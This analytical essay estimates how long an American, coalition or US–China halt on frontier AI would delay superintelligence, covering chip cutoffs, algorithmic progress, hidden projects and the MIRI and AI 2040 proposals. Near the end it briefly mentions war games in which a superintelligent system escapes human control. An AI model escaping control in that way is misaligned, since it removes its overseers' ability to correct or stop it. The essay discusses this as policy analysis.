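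Cutting off finished foreign chips would have the quickest effect, but these chips are American, and Washington can already restrict them without Taiwan, South Korea or Japan joining a halt. China's top developers still rely mainly on Nvidia, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, reports IFP's estimate that chips rented in other countries will supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026. A data-centre owner can end a rental contract in a day, so China could lose that compute almost immediately. Direct sales matter more in the long run. McGuire calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could make in a year until 2028 or 2029.

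The AI Futures Model, the AI Futures group's simulation of AI progress, shows how much the timing matters. In a forum discussion, one of the modellers reported two runs in which compute for training and experiments stopped growing. Both runs cover developers worldwide, not just those in China.

| When compute stops growing | Automated Coder arrives | Time from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
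| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |

Stopping in 2027 delays the Automated Coder (the point at which AI fully automates software engineering) by nine years. Stopping in 2029 delays it by only about one, because by then developers have already installed most of the compute they need and their methods are nearly good enough. The 2029 stop also triples the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, so in total it delays superintelligence by nearly four years.

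An early stop slows progress so much in the AI Futures Model because, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model, compute contributes through both training and experiments. The AI Futures Model assumes that ten times as much compute for experiments makes research about 2.5 times as productive. On that basis, growth in compute currently provides about 70 per cent of the growth in research effort, and extra staff provide the rest. Without more compute, better methods would arrive about half as fast on average over the 12 years to 2039. The direct gains from larger training runs would also stop, so overall progress would be about a quarter as fast.

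Whitfill and colleagues considered a milder shock, in which compute growth slows instead of stopping, and estimated a delay of four years. Both models would underestimate progress if researchers could find better methods without large experiments. The AI Futures runs also depend on one forecaster's parameters and on a version of the model that the group had not released.

Neither run matches China's situation after a cutoff. China would still make some chips, so its compute would grow slowly instead of stopping, but it would start with far less. If the leading American developers have 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones and triple it every year, China has about as much as they had two and a half years earlier. Its starting compute would therefore be closer to that of the early stop than the late one.

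### How better methods make up for missing chips

Better methods let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Without a halt, this wouldn't help China overtake American developers, who would also use the better methods and buy more chips. After a halt, however, the Americans would stay where they stopped, so every improvement would bring China closer. If methods reduce the compute needed by a factor *a* each year, a developer with one sixteenth of the compute reaches the old frontier after

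*t = log 16 ÷ log a*

years, even if it never gets another chip. Distillation has already done part of this work. By IFP's estimate it is worth a factor of four, so the shortfall that remains is only about fourfold.

| Yearly reduction in the compute needed | Time to make up a 16-fold shortfall | Time to make up a fourfold shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.5 years | 15 months |
| 6 times | 1.5 years | 9 months |
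| 16 times | 1 year | 6 months |

The 15 months in the first row is close to the 14 months China would need at half the American pace, so a threefold yearly reduction fits the central estimate for a US-only halt. At either of the faster rates, a chip cutoff could do little to stop China from reaching the old frontier and would mostly affect progress beyond it.

These rates would probably fall once the American companies that produced most of the major ideas stopped and only Chinese developers, with fewer chips, were left to run experiments on larger models. If methods improved half as fast, as in the AI Futures run, a threefold yearly reduction would become about 1.7-fold. Developers would then need five years to make up the 16-fold shortfall and two and a half years to make up the fourfold one.

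But the rates might fall less than this. Chinese developers could still try many ideas that others have published but nobody has fully used. A halt as defined here would also let American engineers keep making existing models cheaper to run, and some of their methods would help anyone training a new model. The coalition would have to decide whether to restrict that research or its publication. Both would be much harder to police than large training runs.

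AI that does research could weaken the limit further. The AI Futures Project once estimated that having 1,000 times as many top researchers, with the same amount of compute, would make progress 25 times faster. The group used this estimate to show how strongly compute limits research. But if a Chinese developer built AI that added that much research talent, the 25-fold speedup would outweigh any plausible slowdown from a chip shortage. A cutoff would therefore gain most of its time before AI could automate research.

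### The delay with the whole coalition

No published forecast gives a delay for this coalition, so it has to be estimated by lowering the value for China's unaided pace. The earlier central case assumed that China's stock of chips would grow two thirds as fast as the American stock would have, and a cutoff would slow that growth. Huawei and its Chinese rivals make roughly a million H100-equivalents a year, and their output would probably stay between one and one and a half million through 2028. If China has 14 per cent of the world's AI compute, as Federal Reserve figures suggested for 2025, its stock is at least three million, because Nvidia alone makes 23 million in 2026. China's stock would then grow by a third to a half in the first year and by less in each later year. That is about a quarter as fast as tripling each year, measured on a logarithmic scale because capability has followed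 the logarithm of compute.

The table again shows the delay in reaching the level that American developers would have reached one year after the halt began. The calculations assume that the United States never resumes and that China starts seven months behind. They also assume that China moves at half the American pace for the first year, because existing chips keep working. After that, its pace is the average of its chip growth and its progress in methods, each as a share of the American rate. The resulting delays are not published forecasts.

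| After the first year | Growth in chips | New methods | China's pace | China catches up after | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods improve fast despite the shortage | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 14 months | 26 months |
| The cutoff leaks | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 15 months | 39 months |
| The cutoff holds | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 16 months | 52 months |
| Machines also fail for lack of repairs | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 18 months | 78 months |

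The delay would therefore be between about two and six and a half years. The central estimate is a little over four years, twice the 26 months for a US-only halt. Not all of that difference can be attributed to the coalition, because American controls on finished chips could slow China to a third of the American pace without help from allies. If that happened after the first year, a US-only halt would delay progress by 39 months, and a coalition that slowed China to a quarter of the American pace would add only 13 months.

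If the United States resumed as soon as China caught up, the coalition would lengthen the delay only from 14 months to 16, because China would catch up before the chip shortage had much effect. Persuading the Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments to give up billions in sales makes little sense for a halt of that length.

The coalition would add more delay for more distant capability levels, until China can make enough chips of its own. Suppose the halt begins at the start of 2027 and the Automated Coder would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Under a US-only halt, with China moving at half the American pace, it would arrive in early 2034. Under a coalition halt, suppose China moves at a quarter of the American pace after the first year and returns to half once it makes its own chips in volume. If volume production began in 2032, as might be possible under weak enforcement, the Automated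 Coder would arrive in early 2036. If strict enforcement delayed volume production until 2037, it would arrive in late 2038. The coalition would thus add two to four and a half years to the delay from a US-only halt.

If the Automated Coder would instead have arrived within a year of the halt, as the AI Futures Project's newer forecasts suggest it might, the figures in the table apply. The central estimate of the gain is then about two years, all of it after China had taken the lead.

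## The smallest group of countries that could secure a given delay

A government planning a halt would first decide how long a delay it wants, then work out which countries it needs. Each country in the group has to stop or slow at least one developer that would otherwise reach the chosen level of AI capability too soon.

### Working backwards from a target

The government first chooses a level and a delay, which together set a deadline. Suppose the level is the one American developers would have reached a year after the halt began, as in the earlier tables, and the delay is three years. The deadline is then four years after the halt begins.

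Next, the coalition lists every developer that could reach the level before the deadline, including laboratories that might move abroad and secret government projects. It can ignore any developer that would be too slow even with all the help that developer is likely to get. It can try to deny chips to the others. If that won't slow a developer enough, the country that hosts it has to join.

For a level one year beyond the old frontier, the fastest pace that an outsider can keep up without breaking the target is

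*highest tolerable pace = (lag + 12) ÷ (delay + 12)*

with both times in months and the pace as a share of the American pace without a halt. The results below are calculations, not published forecasts.

| Developer outside the halt | Lag | One-year delay | Three-year delay | Ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's best developer | 7 months | 79% | 40% | 14% |
| The Gulf's Institute of Foundation Models, by its own researcher's estimate | 6 months | 75% | 38% | 14% |
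| An American laboratory that moves abroad with a tenth of its compute | 11 months | 96% | 48% | 17% |
| Mistral | 20 months | Any likely pace | 67% | 24% |

### Targets of one, three and ten years

The United States probably needs no partners to secure a one-year delay. China would have to progress at almost four fifths of the American pace to make the delay shorter than that, and the central estimate is that it would progress at half the American pace. A relocated laboratory that kept up its old pace would end the delay a month early, but the United States could restrict the laboratory's supply of new chips on its own. The margin is smaller if the United States plans to resume as soon as China catches up, which would happen at 14 months under the central estimate.

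In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a halt led by the United States and China. They expect less from a US-only pause, which they think might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Their only source is a chart of countries' past scores from Artificial Analysis, so the figure probably measures how far China lagged behind the United States, rather than how long a Chinese company would take to catch up during a pause.

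A three-year delay requires holding China to two fifths of the American pace. If American controls on finished chips slowed China to one third after the first year, the delay would be 39 months, so the United States could in theory still achieve three years alone. But a modest leak in the controls would use up the three-month margin. A full cutoff by all the chip-supplying countries raises the central estimate to 52 months. In both cases, someone must also keep new chips from relocated laboratories, because a laboratory working at half its old pace would end the delay two months short of three years.

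Both options require the United States to maintain its halt for more than two and a half years after China overtakes it. If the United States would not accept that, a three-year halt must include China.

A ten-year delay would require China's participation. Without it, the delay would last ten years only if China progressed at a seventh of the American pace, and even the harshest version of the chip cutoff, in which machines fail for lack of repairs, would slow China only to a sixth. China would also probably be making advanced chips in volume well before the ten years ended.

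China and the United States alone would not be enough, though. Scher and colleagues expect that an agreement between the two, without enforcement elsewhere, would fail once the next-closest developer caught up, likely in a couple of years. This estimate also seems to reflect the current lag, since Mistral is about 20 months behind. If Mistral moved at half the American pace, the delay would be a little over four years. For a ten-year delay, the two governments would have to hold every developer in other countries to between a seventh and a quarter of that pace.

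Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* argues that the United States and China could easily control the supply of new chips, because the few companies that design and make them are in those two countries or in states that depend on them. The Dutch refusal to follow the MATCH Act suggests "easily" is too strong. The Dutch might object less to an agreement that included China, since ASML might not have to give up its Chinese customers.

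Existing chips are a bigger problem, because about 12 per cent of the world's high-end AI compute is outside the United States and China. MIRI therefore considers it vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join. It also names Taiwan and the Netherlands as key members because of their place in the supply chain.

| Who halts | One year | Three years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
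| The United States | Probably | Only with very tight chip controls | No |
| The chip-supply coalition | Yes | Probably, with China in the lead | No |
| The United States and China | Probably | Only if they keep chips from everyone else | No |
| The United States, China, the chip suppliers and other countries with many chips | Yes | Yes | Possibly, if they also restrict research |

The published plans contain little about smaller groups. MIRI gives only the two figures above, and the AI Futures Project gives only its estimate for the United States alone. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of AI 2040 guessed that heavy restrictions on the supply of compute could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, but offered no calculation.

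### What the two main plans require

Scher and colleagues want the kind of open-ended halt that MIRI's earlier research agenda described. Members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs above 10²². The 10²⁴ limit is low, since DeepSeek used about four times as much to train R1. Owners would have to put any cluster larger than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. The United States and China would be the first members of the governing council, and each would check the other through inspectors and its own intelligence services.

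The agreement would also ban research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues dislike this part but think it necessary, because the computation needed for a given capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At half their rated speed, 16 H100 chips would need about two years for a training run of 10²⁴ operations, and about 200 years for one a hundred times larger, which is nearer the scale of recent frontier models. After six years of unrestricted research at that rate of progress, the same chips could match the larger run's capability in a little over three months. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of seven.

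The AI Futures Project's AI 2040: Plan A, in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, is closer to pacing than to a halt. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote it, describes it in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Members would forbid AI from rapidly improving itself but let it progress until it outperformed top human experts in the mid-2030s, then pause. Companies would publish nearly all their research so that outsiders could spot dangerous work. The agreement would start with the United States and China and expand over a year or two to most major countries, because some have their own AI programmes and others supply parts for chips.

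These rules on research also affect how many countries each plan needs. MIRI's ban would slow developers outside the agreement, so members could leave more of them out. Plan A's openness would help outsiders progress faster, and Kokotajlo wants other countries and companies to catch up so that nobody has a monopoly. Nearly every country with a serious AI programme would therefore eventually have to join Plan A.

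Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan assumes other countries will join. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the plan for explaining in detail how governments would watch each other's chips but saying almost nothing about how they would make decisions together. A ten-year agreement would need procedures for this because its members would have to settle many disputes about which research is too dangerous.

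### Middle powers acting first

Middle powers such as Britain, Japan and South Korea have some influence over AI but can't compete for the lead. If they halted only their own developers, frontier AI would advance almost exactly as fast as before. Some campaigners nevertheless want them to form a coalition first and then press the superpowers to join.

One proposed treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its people. Members would stop selling AI hardware and software to countries outside the treaty and stop buying AI services from them. If an outsider kept advancing its AI, members would jointly impose sanctions, then embargoes, and in extreme cases claim a right of self-defence. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan produce about a quarter of world output but have less than a tenth of the population, so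 they would need India or several other populous countries to meet the population threshold.

Their strongest leverage would be over chips. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could in principle stop supplying both superpowers. In the AI Futures run described earlier, ending compute growth everywhere at the start of 2027 delayed the Automated Coder by nine years, so these four countries could in theory secure a long delay without either superpower's cooperation.

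In practice, the United States could probably break up such a group. Intel and Micron make advanced processors and memory domestically, ASML depends on American components, and the three Asian members rely on American military protection. A cutoff would also take years to have much effect, giving Washington plenty of time to apply pressure.

Forethought, a research nonprofit, gives middle powers nearly the opposite advice. It argues that the United States needs their help to beat China, and that they should give it and use that need as leverage. Countries that took this advice might join a US-led halt but would be unlikely to start one that Washington opposed.

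### Hidden projects, departures and idle chips

Plan A estimates that large data centres contain about 99 per cent of the compute useful for AI progress. Inspectors can find these fairly easily. Kokotajlo argues that a secret project using the remaining compute could not keep up with the projects that members could see. This argument works for pacing, but under a complete halt the visible projects would stop, and the secret one would be the fastest still running.

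If a government somehow gathered the entire remaining 1 per cent, it would have between a tenth and a fifth of the compute OpenAI had in 2025. IFP's conversion puts a project of that size seven to 11 months behind. If the project got no new chips and methods improved half as fast as before, it would advance at a quarter of the old American pace, and the delay would be about six years. If it had only a tenth of the hidden compute, the delay would be nine or ten years.

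But if methods kept improving at their old rate, even the smaller project would move at half speed, and the delay would be just over four years. Limiting research would therefore do more to reach a ten-year delay than finding nine tenths of the hidden chips. But it would be much harder to verify, although Scher and colleagues think at most tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

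A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog argues that China would gain by signing an agreement and running a secret project anyway, because the agreement would slow the United States. The United States would face the same temptation. Members could reduce it by inspecting sites and protecting whistleblowers, but they could never be sure they had found every secret project.

A member might also leave openly. Under MIRI's agreement, a departing country would have 12 months to help neutralise its large chip clusters, and would still face sanctions, cyberattacks or the seizure of its hardware if it then pursued superintelligence. A country prepared to break the agreement might not comply. Scher and colleagues accept this risk so that people can keep using existing AI. If members instead dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a country that left might need a decade or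 more to rebuild both.

The chips that accumulate during an agreement can also cost it part of its delay when it ends. Kokotajlo gives the example of developers who are a year from superintelligence in 2029 and, thanks to new data centres, only a month from it when an agreement collapses in 2033. The net delay is

*net delay = length of halt − (time left at the start − time left at the end)*

which here is 48 − (12 − 1), or 37 months. The rebound removes 11 months and can never remove more than the 12 that were left at the start. The greater danger is that governments would have one month to supervise work that would otherwise have taken a year.

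The earlier a halt begins, the more of its delay can be lost to growth in compute while it lasts. If developers were four years from superintelligence when a four-year halt began and one year from it when the halt ended, the net delay would be only one year. A government that wants a ten-year delay therefore has to limit the growth of compute as well as its use, or be able to remove the new chips if the agreement fails.

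Plan A takes the second approach. Each side could disable the other's new data centres through their chips, or by seizing those built in third countries. In Kokotajlo's example, the United States would build in Mongolia and China in Canada. Friedman replies that if the sites were this vulnerable, a government could be tempted to strike first or could destroy them because of a false alarm. Kokotajlo admits that a country might let a rival go ahead because retaliation would wreck its own economy.

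### Whether an American halt would bring China in

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate at home first and approach China afterwards if China races ahead. An essay in the online magazine Persuasion similarly recommends that the United States ban superintelligence at home while working towards an international agreement. One argument for acting at home first is that China might follow.

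Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give that hope a theoretical basis. They treat the race as a trust dilemma, in which each country would prefer that nobody raced but races because it expects the other to. Let *fear* be how much worse off China would be if it stopped alone than if both countries raced, and *gain* how much China prefers a joint halt to racing ahead of a stopped America. China should then stop if it thinks the chance that the United States will really stop is greater than

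*fear ÷ (fear + gain)*

If China's leaders think they would lose three times as much by halting while others continued as they would gain from a joint halt, they have to be at least 75 per cent sure that the other countries will keep to the halt before they join. A halt written into law and open to inspection could give them that confidence far better than a promise. But if they would rather win the race than see it end, they would count a joint halt as a loss and would not join, however sure they were that the others would comply.

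Kokotajlo suspects that this is roughly the situation today. He thinks China's leaders probably don't take the risk of losing control of AI very seriously and believe that time is on their side. He says they might change their minds if they come to understand the danger, or if they realise that America's advantage in compute will keep them behind when superintelligence arrives.

The case against halting first follows from the second reason, although Kokotajlo doesn't draw that conclusion. A country that fears losing a race has less reason to negotiate once its rival has stopped, and each month of waiting would improve China's position.

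This objection is strong against a permanent ban like the one Sanders and Casar propose. It is weaker against a halt that lapses after eight months unless China joins, because the United States would then still be about three months ahead and have many times more chips. Its threat to resume would be believable, and Chinese leaders would have seen that Washington was willing to stop. The AI Futures Project suggests a similar rule for its proposed limits on risk. The United States would adjust them if China adopted similar regulation and relax them if China sped up.

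Political conditions could also change quickly. In about 100 war games run by Kokotajlo's team, the American and Chinese players quite often agreed to shut AI down, but usually after a superintelligent system had already escaped control. The players were volunteers, so the games are weak evidence about real governments.

The chip controls that would help the United States secure a three-year delay without China could make a ten-year agreement with China harder to reach. Kokotajlo thinks the controls have probably already made cooperation less likely, partly because they encourage smuggling. If the Chinese government doesn't know where all the smuggled chips are, it can't prove to the United States that nobody is using them.
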